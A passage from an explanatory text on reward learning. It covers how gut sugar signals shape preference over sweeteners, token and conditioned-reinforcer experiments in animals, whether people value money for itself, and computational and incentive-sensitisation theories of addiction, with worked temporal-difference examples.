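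The cells respond to sucrose and sucralose with different chemical signals. Glucose, which the gut splits off from sucrose, enters a cell through a transporter and makes the cell release glutamate. Sucralose instead acts on a taste receptor on the cell, which makes the cell release ATP. Of the 54 nerve cells further along that the researchers imaged, many responded to either sucrose or sucralose, but none responded to both.

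To test whether these signals affect choice, Buchanan and colleagues built an optical fibre flexible enough to stay in a moving gut. They gave mice that already preferred sucrose an hour to choose between sucrose and sucralose. The five control mice took 90.8% of their drink from the sucrose bottle. The eight mice with gut cells that the light could silence took 58.9% from it, though they drank as much in total. The groups were small, but blocking glutamate in the gut of four other mice had a similar effect.

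In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) traced the path further, to brainstem neurons that respond to sugar but not to artificial sweeteners. In one test, described in *Learning of food preferences*, mice could choose between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K for 48 hours. They drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when the researchers silenced this pathway, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar but were still attracted to sweetness. The innate reward of sweet taste therefore does not depend on the signal from the gut.

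The vagus nerve may not be the only route. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer a flavour paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve's branches below the diaphragm. Evidence that people have the same pathway is limited. Buchanan and colleagues grew intestinal tissue from one human donor, and it released glutamate in response to sugar but not sucralose. This suggests that people have a similar sensor, but it is not evidence that the sensor guides what they drink.

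### From nutrient to flavour

In rodents, glucose delivered straight to the stomach can make a flavour attractive even if the animal never tastes anything sweet. A mouse that drinks cherry-flavoured water while glucose enters its stomach, and grape-flavoured water on days without glucose, will come to prefer cherry. The temporal-difference rule explains this easily. The gut signal is better than the mouse predicted, and this prediction error raises the value of the flavour that came before it. The nerve's quick response helps because it leaves little time for other events between the flavour and the signal.

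A sugary drink then brings two rewards, one from its taste and one from the gut. In this example, the taste triggers a reward of 0.4 and the gut signal a reward of 0.6. For simplicity, we assume they arrive together, with α = 0.5. The table shows the value of a drink after each serving.

| Servings | New drink with sugar | New drink with sweetener | Familiar sugary drink, now with sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|
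| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| Many | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the main prediction. Someone who grew up on sugary cola and switches to a version with sweetener should gradually want it somewhat less. But the decline stops at 0.4, because each sip still triggers the innate reward for sweetness.

The prediction also depends on the person being able to tell the drinks apart. If she cannot, and half of her drinks contain sugar, the value of both kinds will settle at 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The sweetener will keep some value because of the sugar, and sugar will lose some. Studying a related effect in rats, Swithers and Davidson proposed that if sweetness often comes without calories, the body prepares less well for sweet foods that do contain them, and the animal regulates its energy intake less accurately.

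The silencing experiment does not fit the simplest version of this account. The mice had already learned to prefer sucrose, so the cached value of its flavour should have lasted for a while after the gut signal was silenced, then faded and needed relearning. But their preference was back to normal the next time they chose without the light. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the mice had temporarily lost the ability to tell which drink was sugar. The gut signal may therefore help an animal identify a drink within minutes, as well as train the value of its flavour.

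### Sweeteners after experience

Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues tested the prediction in animals in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (2012). Taste alone produced a preference and made the animals consume more. This result, like the reactions of newborns, counts against a stronger possibility they considered, that sweetness is pleasant only because nutrients usually follow it. But sweetness without nutrition was a much weaker reward. Over time, the animals worked harder for sucrose but not for sweetness alone. Saccharin, another sweetener without calories, triggered far less dopamine release after earlier exposure to it. Earlier exposure to sucrose caused no such drop.

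The difference also appears in the response to cues that come before food. *Sucrose-predictive cues evoke greater phasic dopamine release than saccharin-predictive cues* (McCutcheon, Beeler and Roitman, 2011) reports this result in the nucleus accumbens. Part of the difference may come from taste, since the animals may have liked saccharin less. The drop after exposure is better evidence of learning because it compares responses to saccharin before and after exposure.

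### Single drinks in people

People who drink sweeteners every day ought to provide the best test, but most brain-imaging studies measure the response to a single drink. In the largest recent one of these, *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) gave 75 young adults three drinks on separate mornings before breakfast. One was water, one contained 75 g of sucrose, and one contained enough sucralose to taste equally sweet.

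The researchers measured blood flow in the hypothalamus, which helps to control appetite. In its lateral part, the response to sucralose was larger than the response to sucrose by 0.079 on their scale, and larger than the response to water by 0.078. Both differences were about 2.8 times their standard errors. People were hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, by 0.575 points (standard error 0.16), but no hungrier than after water (a difference of −0.09, with the same standard error). Sucralose therefore did not reduce hunger as sugar did, but it did not increase hunger either.

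A different drink also stood out on each measure, sucralose for blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus and sucrose for hunger. This blood flow evidently does not directly measure how hungry someone feels, so the scans alone cannot show that sucralose stimulates appetite.

Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, found no difference in the hypothalamus. Their 30 healthy-weight volunteers drank plain water and five flavoured waters on different days. One flavoured water contained 25 g of sucrose, and the others contained sucralose or other sweeteners. On a 100-point scale, hunger was 6.7 points lower after sucrose than after water, and 5.0 points lower after sucralose. The volunteers could tell which drink was plain water, so expectation may have contributed.

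Sweetness alone could plausibly reduce hunger a little. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* reports that some appetite-suppressing neurons in mice respond about as strongly when the mice lick sucralose as when they lick glucose. These neurons do not respond when sucralose goes directly into the stomach.

Smeets and colleagues did find a difference in the ventral tegmental area. Half an hour after the drink, the change in blood flow there, relative to the brain's overall blood flow, was 10.6 percentage points higher for sucralose than for sucrose. For water, it was 7.6 points higher than for sucrose. A simple prediction-error account would suggest lower blood flow after sucralose than after sucrose, since missing sugar should reduce dopamine firing. But prediction errors last a fraction of a second, and blood flow half an hour later may reflect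 fullness instead, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the findings in mice.

The sweetener manufacturer Tate & Lyle paid for this trial, helped to design it, made the drinks and approved the final version of the paper, and one of the researchers worked there. The funding matters most for the null result in the hypothalamus, which suits the company and which a weak test could easily produce. The sugary drink contained 25 g of sugar, a third as much as in the 2025 trial, and the researchers acknowledge that their study may have been too small. But they registered the trial in advance, analysed the main results without knowing who had drunk what, and reported the midbrain difference. A dose of 25 g is also realistic for flavoured water. The null result is credible for a drink like that, but it does not refute the 2025 result for 75 g.

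### Months of sweetener

Neither trial tested whether sweetness becomes less appealing with experience. Longer trials have mostly measured health outcomes. *Effects of Short-Term (14-Day) Intake of Sucrose and Non-Caloric Sweeteners* found no significant difference in blood glucose regulation between sucrose, saccharin and stevia. This doesn't show whether the sweeteners became less appealing, because people could like a drink less without any change in their blood glucose.

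In *The Effect of Non‐Nutritive Sweeteners' Consumption on Body Weight*, seven people taking sucralose weighed an average of 60.2 kg after six weeks, compared with 58.4 kg for seven controls (p = 0.650). Based on the spread of weights in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 kg, so the trial could have missed anything short of a very large effect.

Chakravartti and colleagues note that studies following people over time link sweeteners to weight gain, whereas randomised trials find neutral or beneficial effects on weight. People who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks, which would produce such a link even if the sweetener did no harm. Smeets and colleagues describe sweetened drinks without calories as equivalent to water in their effects on weight. Readers might discount that summary because of its funding, but it is consistent with Chakravartti and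 colleagues' account of the randomised trials.

None of this measures the learned value of a flavour. A direct test would be to give people two unfamiliar, equally sweet flavours for several weeks, one with sugar and one with sweetener, and then let them choose between the flavours when both have the same contents. The prediction has good support in rodents but remains largely untested in people.

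### An incomplete correction

In rodents, learning only partly corrects the reward from sweetness without calories. It shifts their choices towards sugar when they have both drinks, and it makes a familiar sweetener less attractive. They remain attracted to sweetness itself, as the rule predicts. The experiments do not show what share of the reward is learned, so the 0.4 and 0.6 in the example could easily have been 0.2 and 0.8.

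The signal that provides the correction is also a proxy for energy. The gut cells detect glucose entering through a transporter, not the energy the body gets from it. Buchanan and colleagues triggered the same nerve response with an altered form of glucose that enters the cells but can't be used by the body. In Tan and colleagues' tests, mice came to prefer this substance to acesulfame K. Fructose supplies energy but produced no response in the nerve, and *Dietary sugars* reports that mice unable to taste sweetness learned to prefer glucose but not fructose. Adding the altered glucose to a diet drink might therefore defeat the correction too.

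A correction towards sugar does not necessarily improve fitness either. It would help an animal that often runs short of food, but the nurse has plenty to eat. If diet cola slowly lost its appeal and she went back to the sugary kind, her learning would have worked as it does in mice, but she might be less healthy. She may also keep buying diet cola for reasons unrelated to sweetness, such as wanting the caffeine or trying to avoid calories.

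## Cues and tokens sought for themselves

Sweetness is rewarding from birth, but people have to learn to want coins. A coin is a means if someone wants it only for what it buys, and it has become an end if they would keep pursuing it even when it no longer led to anything else they wanted. As Rigoli points out, one thing can be both. A runner may enjoy running and also do it for her health, and if she lost one reason she would still have the other. An observer can't tell which reason she has just by watching her run, or whether an animal that works for a token wants it as a means or an end.

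### Chimpanzees that earned poker chips

In experiments published in 1936, John Wolfe gave six young chimpanzees at Yale a vending machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, some of them learned to use it quickly. A six-year-old called Moos watched the experimenter insert a single chip, then picked another off the floor, pushed it into the slot and waited for his grape. When Wolfe threw down white chips together with brass slugs that fitted the slot but delivered nothing, the chimpanzees at first grabbed both, but within a few days they had all learned the difference. Three females who shared a cage stole chips from one another and left the slugs on the floor.

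Wolfe then taught the chimpanzees to lift a weighted handle for grapes, and later replaced the grapes with chips. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but not at all for slugs. In one ten-minute session, Moos earned 185 chips by lifting an 18-pound handle. Velt refused to work if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips, while Moos and Bimba kept working for chips they could not spend until the next day.

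Cowles published further token experiments with chimpanzees in 1937. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both men's work as evidence that chimpanzees can relate a food's value to a token and respond similarly to the two.

Some writers concluded that the chips were symbols to the chimpanzees. The psychologist B. F. Skinner disagreed. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Some Relations Between Behavior Modification and Basic Research*, he recalls training a rat to behave similarly, to show that ordinary conditioning could explain the chimpanzees' behavior. His experiment shows that an animal can use tokens without higher mental processes, but it does not show that the chimpanzees used them that way.

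Some details suggest that the chimpanzees knew what their chips would buy. When Wolfe added red chips that bought a drink of water, thirsty animals ignored the chips for grapes and took the red ones. They had practised with the new chips, so separate cached values for hunger and thirst could also explain this choice. Cached values can't so easily explain how a female called Bula used a yellow chip, which bought a piggyback ride to her home cage. While she was buying grapes, the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged round it, seized a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and leapt onto his back. This is a single anecdote from a magazine, but if Bula had never used a yellow chip to get away from something frightening, she must have worked out that it would help.

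Moos also worked less when he already had chips. With none, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes, but when Wolfe gave him 30 chips first, he lifted it 13 times. This makes sense if he wanted chips for the grapes, since he already had 30 grapes to come. However, animals and people can also have enough of something they enjoy for its own sake.

### Working for a cue alone

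Wolfe's chimpanzees could usually spend their chips eventually, so the experiments could not show whether they wanted the chips for their own sake. *The amygdala* describes a stricter test. The experimenter first pairs a cue, such as a tone, with food, and then gives the animal two levers. One lever produces the tone without food, and the other does nothing. If the animal learns to press for the tone, psychologists call the tone a conditioned reinforcer.

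Presses on the lever that does nothing show whether the animal is merely restless. Experimenters also need to check whether it simply likes triggering sounds, for example by testing a tone that never came before food.

The temporal-difference rule can explain how an animal learns the new action. Suppose that α = 0.5, γ = 1, and a tone has a value of 1 from earlier pairings with food. Each press moves the value of pressing halfway towards the tone's current value. Each tone without food then halves the tone's value. For comparison, the last column shows what would happen if the tone triggered a reward of 1 every time, as an innate reward would, and the rat expected nothing to follow it.

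| Presses | Value of the tone | Value of pressing | Value of pressing if the tone triggers a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.938 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third column, the rat learns to press and then stops, because the tone's value was a prediction of food and that prediction keeps failing. Psychologists call this decline extinction. In the last column, no prediction has failed, so the rat keeps pressing.

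Real animals behave more like the rat in the third column. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating choices if the animal keeps encountering them without any innate reward. Learning can therefore make a cue attractive, but that attraction is not permanent like the innate reward of sweetness.

A rat might press the lever because the tone has a cached value or because it expects food. Either way, it would give up when no food came, so extinction cannot distinguish the two explanations. To separate them, the experimenter has to make the food unattractive before the rat first encounters the lever.

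### Pressing for a cue after the sugar is spoiled

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) used this method in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue came before a sugar solution. The researchers then gave them the solution together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just tasted. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar.

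The rats pressed, although a rat that relied on planning should not have. A cached value for the cue would still have been high, because the illness followed the sugar and not the cue. Rigoli concludes that the rats wanted the cue for itself, and adds that a 2008 experiment by Burke and colleagues supports the finding.

This conclusion depends on the rats having discovered that they no longer liked sugar. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* describes experiments by Balleine and his colleagues in which rats became ill after eating a food and still worked vigorously for it later. They worked much less only if they had tasted the food again in the meantime and found it disgusting. A rat that had not made this discovery might press for the cue because it still expected something pleasant. Pairing the food with illness more than once can reduce this risk, because the rat tastes the food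 again the second time.

The salt experiment suggests that responses to cues do not always depend on tasting the outcome again. But the rats in the 2005 experiment had to perform a new action to get the cue, so tasting the outcome again may have mattered there.

Evidence from brain damage suggests that an animal can want a cue for the food it predicts or for itself. Burke and colleagues damaged the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes, in rats. Rigoli interprets their results as showing that this area matters for the first kind of wanting but not the second.

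An earlier experiment by Pears and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. Rats with damage to the same area could learn a new action for an innate reward but not for a cue. If the cue had kept a value of its own, those rats should still have worked for it at least a little. Perhaps they had learned to want the cue mainly as a sign of food, and this could depend on how the researchers trained them.

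### A cue one step further from the food

Robert Rescorla, an American psychologist, studied cues that never come directly before food. In the 1980 version that Rigoli describes, animals first learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light, with no food in this second stage. Rescorla next devalued the food, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. The animals then lost their learned response to the light but still responded to the tone.

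An animal that only planned would have responded to neither cue, since both led to a food it no longer wanted, while one that relied only on cached values would have responded to both. The animals seem to have evaluated the light by thinking of the food and to have kept a separate value for the tone.

The tone could have acquired its value the same way the lever press in the table did. During the second stage, the light still had value from its pairings with food, so each change from tone to light produced a positive prediction error. The animal did not need to remember at that stage which food the light had predicted.

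Rescorla and Rizley found something similar with fear. Rats learned that one cue came before an electric shock and that a second cue came before the first. The researchers then repeatedly presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second cue. They apparently feared it without expecting it to lead to anything they still feared.

### From cached value to acquired reward

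Rigoli concludes from these experiments that a cue that comes directly before food becomes partly a means of getting the food and partly an end, while a cue one step further away can become only an end. In his account, the animal first caches a value for the cue, and this value later enters the reward function it uses for planning. The animal can then plan how to get the cue, just as it might for food.

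He mentions the objection that a cached value cannot, by definition, be part of the reward function, and replies that this is too strict if we want to ask whether reward functions can be learned at all. The reply is reasonable as a choice of words, but extinction still matters, because a value that disappears after repeated failed predictions behaves differently from a reward for sweetness or warmth. "Acquired reward" is a fair name for a cue that an animal seeks regardless of the food's present value, provided we remember that the cue may need occasional pairings with something else to stay attractive.

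The argument about the more distant cue also combines two kinds of evidence. Parkinson and colleagues measured whether rats would work for a cue, whereas Rescorla measured the response a cue triggered. Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals will work for the more distant cue after the food loses its value. The animals might not, because the earlier comparison of salt cues with lever pressing suggested that the brain may revalue cues and actions differently.

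Rats become less sensitive to devaluation after long practice with a lever, and Rigoli suggests that long training with a cue might likewise turn it from a means into an end. This is plausible but, as he notes, untested. An extinguished response to a food cue can return when the animal meets the cue in a different place or after some time has passed. Rigoli says a conditioned reinforcer might also regain its power in this way, but that researchers have not studied the question systematically.

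Rigoli extends the account to punishments. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for shock, and animals prefer options that produce a cue meaning no shock is coming. In both cases, a neutral event comes to affect choices. But the safety cue has not passed a test like the one with spoiled sugar, so the animals may want it only because it means they are safe.

Rigoli suggests that evolution lets animals pursue things that have no use in themselves because doing so saves effort, as caching does in general. If a cue nearly always leads to food, an animal can plan as far as the cue and stop there.

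### Some rats go to the lever and some go to the tray

Not every animal finds the same cue attractive. In a common procedure, a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food arrives in a tray. The food comes whatever the rat does. In a 2011 study, Flagel and colleagues distinguished rats that approach the lever (sign-tracking) from rats that use it only as a signal and go to the tray (goal-tracking).

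Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever predicts food, or they would not respond when it appears, but different things attract them. The same pairings can evidently make a cue desirable to one animal and merely informative to another, so we cannot tell how attractive a cue has become just by counting how often it came before food.

The rats at the lever may not be using cached values, since in the salt experiment the rats' attraction to a lever depended on what the lever predicted. The rats at the tray may be going there out of habit rather than planning.

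Amaya, Stott and Smith pair a food reward with illness to test whether the pursuit of attractive cues depends on the reward's value or can become habitual. Addiction researchers use rats that approach levers to model how drug cues lead to relapse, so the answer affects how well the model fits people who no longer enjoy the drug.

### The raccoon that kept its coins

In the examples so far, learning determined how attractive a cue was. Innate behaviour can also affect what an animal does with something it has learned to value. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, shops and television, and by 1961 had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their attempt to train a raccoon to put money in a metal box for food.

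The raccoon quickly learned to pick up one coin. When the Brelands added the box, he had trouble letting go of the coin. He rubbed it against the inside, pulled it back out and held it tightly for several seconds before dropping it. When they required two coins, he spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse with time even though it never earned him food, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

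Pigs trained to put large wooden coins in a piggy bank did well at first. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and was not getting enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the behaviour, the Brelands found.

If the raccoon had chosen actions only by the food they bring, he should have rubbed the coins less with practice. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per second and food is worth 1. Depositing the coins and getting food in five seconds is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Rubbing them for a minute first reduces that to 0.99⁶⁵, or about 0.52.

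The Brelands pointed out that raccoons rub and wash food in the wild, which may, for example, help remove the shell of a crayfish. Pigs root for their food. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for cases where learned behaviour gradually gives way to innate behaviour that the species uses to get food. They considered it a clear failure of conditioning theory, in particular of the assumption that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well.

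The theory of learned value can explain much of this behavior if we add innate responses to it. Because the coins came before food, the raccoon learned to value them as cues for food. He then treated them somewhat as he would treat food, and rubbed them because of an evolved response. According to Dayan and Berridge, an innate response to a cue saves an animal from searching through all its possible actions for a suitable one, but it is inflexible when the usual response does not suit the situation.

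Learned value is only part of the explanation, because the objects themselves also mattered. In another Breland display, chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but at least a fifth of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor instead, as if breaking open a seed pod. The chickens had already earned food with stationary capsules and had almost never done this to them. The problem began when the capsules came rolling towards them.

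The Brelands joked that the raccoon rubbed his coins like a miser, but he may have been trying to prepare a meal rather than keep the coins. The effect of hunger on the pigs suggests that their coins also remained closely connected with food. The Brelands did not devalue the food, so we cannot tell whether any of these animals had come to want the coins for their own sake.

### Money

It is still unclear whether people want money for itself. In 1953 Skinner suggested that a cue becomes a stronger acquired reward if it has come before several kinds of innate reward, such as food and water, instead of only one. He called such cues generalised reinforcers, and the usual examples are money, praise and good grades. Rigoli reports that experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Wolfe's chimpanzees worked hard for chips they could exchange only for grapes, so a token does not need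 many uses to motivate work.

Rigoli has proposed that the number of situations matters more than the number of rewards. On his account, someone who spends money in the markets of several towns should come to value money more than someone who buys the same things in only one. He says the idea fits some circumstantial evidence but still needs systematic tests.

A simpler explanation is that people want money because they know what it buys. The nurse can want a £20 note because she knows the supermarket will take it, even without a history of pairings. This could also explain why money seems attractive in almost any mood. If a token can buy either a meal worth 1 to a hungry person or a drink worth 0.8, then after a large meal the food is worth 0 to her, but the token is still worth 0.8 because she can buy the drink. A token that bought only food would be worth nothing. The general appeal of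 money therefore does not show that it has become an acquired reward.

A fair devaluation test would have to remove everything that money buys. Suppose the nurse hears on the radio that shops no longer accept an old banknote. Its cached value would not change, because she has never had trouble spending one. If she planned, she would stop accepting the notes immediately. Most people would surely refuse them at once, so knowledge must account for a large part of money's value. They might still be reluctant to throw the notes away, and a cached value could explain that.

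If money were only a conditioned reinforcer, extinction should make it less attractive to someone who earns it for years without spending it. Yet many people save for decades and still want more. Planning explains this easily, because they expect to use the money later or leave it to their children. A defender of Skinner could reply that even unspent savings bring a feeling of security or other people's respect, so the pairings never stop. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test outside a laboratory. People may also come to value money by seeing how others treat it, without experiencing any pairing themselves.

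*Token reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2018) describes a scheme, reported by Ayllon and Azrin in 1965, in which adult psychiatric patients earned tokens for work and for looking after themselves. Three times a day, they could exchange the tokens for cigarettes, snacks or passes to leave the site. Similar schemes followed in classrooms, prisons and clinics. These schemes show that tokens can motivate people, but people may want the tokens only for what they buy.

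Researchers have also compared tokens directly with the rewards they buy. According to *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* (2020), earlier studies found that the two had similar effects on behaviour, but their tests of tokens also included those rewards, so they could not show how well tokens would have worked alone.

Brain scans do not show whether people value money for itself either. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a study of 1,140 people aged 19, in which winning money or sweets activated the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex. That activation, like the striatum's response to winnings in the L-DOPA experiment, leaves this uncertain.

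A gambling experiment by Pittig and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, gives somewhat better evidence that learned cues can affect people's choices. People avoided options that paired money with a cue they had learned to associate with punishment, apparently because the cue made the outcome less attractive. But the punishment was still unpleasant at the time of the test, so the experiment does not show that people avoided the cue for itself.

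A nurse who inherits a fortune and still takes every extra shift might be acting on a cached value for pay. If so, her eagerness should fade as each payday makes no difference to her life. If she is just as eager ten years later, a cached value for pay is a poor explanation, and it would make more sense to ask whether she likes the work or her colleagues.

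## Addictive drugs and dopamine medication

A sweetener triggers an innate reward through the tongue, and signals from the gut later correct part of what the animal has learned. Many addictive drugs instead act on the brain's dopamine system itself. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, amphetamine makes them release more, and nicotine and heroin raise dopamine indirectly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, these drugs alter the signal that teaches the brain what to value. A person could then learn from each dose as if it had been better than expected, even after hundreds of identical doses.

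### An error that prediction cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish worked out what would follow from this. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) adds an amount D to the temporal-difference error, to represent the dopamine that the drug produces directly:

error = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The rule sets the error to whichever is larger, the ordinary error plus D or D alone. The error after a dose can therefore never be less than D, however much the person expected.

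Suppose that r = 1, D = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and that nothing follows the drug. The last column shows what would happen if the drug were a larger reward of 1.2, with no floor.

| Dose | Ordinary error | Error with the drug | Value afterwards | Value if the drug were only a reward of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.125 |
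| 5 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.163 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 1.199 |
| 100 | −9.65 | 0.2 | 10.75 | 1.2 |

The value passes 1 on the third dose. From the fourth dose on, the error is always 0.2, so the value rises by 0.1 with each dose, without limit. In the last column, the prediction comes to match the reward and learning stops, so the unlimited growth comes from the floor. If a drug were only very pleasant, its value would level off, as it would for an unusually good meal.

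In Redish's account, people first take a drug because of r, and D gradually makes their use compulsive. The model also explains why they might become less sensitive to price. The drug's value keeps growing, so a price of 0.5 is almost half that value after three doses but less than 5% of it after 100. The value of food levels off, so the same price continues to matter.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows forever, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. In another version of the model, dopamine becomes 1% less effective with each dose. With the numbers above, value would then level off at about 10.6, still far more than the drug's reward of 1.

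The model predicts two rises in dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a fully predicted natural reward produces only the rise at the cue. Redish cites an experiment in which rats showed both rises after learning that a light and sound came before cocaine. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) adds that later work found the two rises in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which a model with a single signal did not predict. Researchers also knew already that cocaine raises dopamine, so the second rise is weak evidence that the animal learns from it.

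### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

Blocking is a better test because it measures learning. An animal normally learns little about a second cue when the first already fully predicts the reward, as in the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. If the reward is a drug, Redish's rule gives an error of at least 0.2 on every pairing. With α = 0.5, the second cue should gain at least 0.1 in value each time, even though it adds no information.

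Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested another consequence of the floor. As Redish describes the experiment, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other.

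Suppose the remaining lever starts with a value of 1, and the smaller dose has r = 0.5 and D = 0.1. After one dose, an ordinary learner would lower the lever's value to 0.75. Under Redish's rule, the error would be 0.1 and the value would rise to 1.05, so a disappointing dose would make the lever more attractive. The rats did not behave as this rule predicts.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps dopamine in place for longer but also makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine increases their brief bursts of firing, which are the supposed teaching signal.

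Researchers assigned 134 male rats to receive either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten days, some rats in each condition experienced a light or tone together with the reward, while others experienced the two separately. For four more days, a second cue always accompanied the reward. The rats could then press two levers, one that produced only the second cue and one that did nothing. The table gives the share of presses on the lever that produced the cue, where 0.5 means no preference.

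| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With food, the rats worked less for the second cue if the first had already predicted the reward, an effect called blocking. With nicotine, this difference disappeared, but neither nicotine group showed a significant preference for the second cue, so there may have been no learning to block. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine was also not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

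Jaffe and colleagues then examined the quarter of the rats that had worked hardest for the first cue. In the nicotine group, these seven rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. For eight comparable rats in the food group, the drop from 92% to 66% was significant. The researchers concluded that blocking fails in rats that respond strongly to nicotine.

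This conclusion rests on only seven rats. A test with so few animals could easily miss a real drop, and the rats that score highest on one test tend to score lower on another, whatever the reward. Redish later wrote that these rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine, as his model predicted. However, each rat received only one of the two rewards, so the experiment cannot show that.

Redish also replies more broadly that most rats, like most people who try a drug, never become addicted. Some rats will cross an electrified floor to reach cocaine, and the model may apply only to them. This is reasonable, but it means that an average across all rats could almost never count against the model. Researchers would need to identify the rats that persist despite shocks and then test them for blocking. When Redish reviewed the evidence in 2021, nobody knew whether these were the rats that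 failed to show blocking.

### When wanting outgrows liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different explanation of addiction, incentive sensitisation, in 1993 and defend it in a review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). The Robinson who ran the salt experiment with Berridge is a different person. They argue that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive in vulnerable people, and that the change can last for years. Because dopamine produces "wanting" and not pleasure, drug cues then trigger stronger "wanting" while the drug itself feels no better, or even worse.

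The system responds too strongly to particular cues, especially in places where the person has used the drug or when they are under stress, but it is not overactive all the time. For example, flight attendants who smoke usually feel little craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, sensitisation would raise the multiplier κ. If κ rises from 1 to 3, the pull of a drug cue with a learned value of 1 also rises from 1 to 3. The learned value is still accurate, whereas under Redish's rule it is too high.

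The two accounts therefore make different predictions about abstinence. A value that changes only through prediction errors should stay the same while a person encounters neither the drug nor its cues. Yet craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the brain's short-term tolerance to the drug hides the sensitisation at first and then fades. Redish's rule would need an extra mechanism to explain the rise.

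### Evidence that the two separate

The theory depends on distinguishing desire for a reward from enjoyment of it. As in the salt experiment, researchers judge a rat's enjoyment by signs such as licking its lips at a sweet taste. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine receptors to reduce this licking, but the drugs had no effect on it.

The researchers then destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, and would have starved even with food available. When the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still licked their lips normally. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it was followed by illness, so their expressions were not a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their signs of enjoyment.

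In a more extreme experiment, researchers made rats pursue something painful. Rats usually touch an electrified rod once or twice and then avoid it. The researchers used a laser to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, an area that can activate the dopamine system, whenever the rats encountered the rod. The rats kept returning to it despite the shocks, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. Rats that received the same stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the opposite.

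This is good evidence that an animal can pursue something that gives it no pleasure. But it does not favour sensitisation over a learning account, because the stimulation could have acted as a positive prediction error and raised the rod's value.

In people too, drugs that reduce dopamine activity make volunteers want rewards less without making them like the rewards less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about seeking such things.

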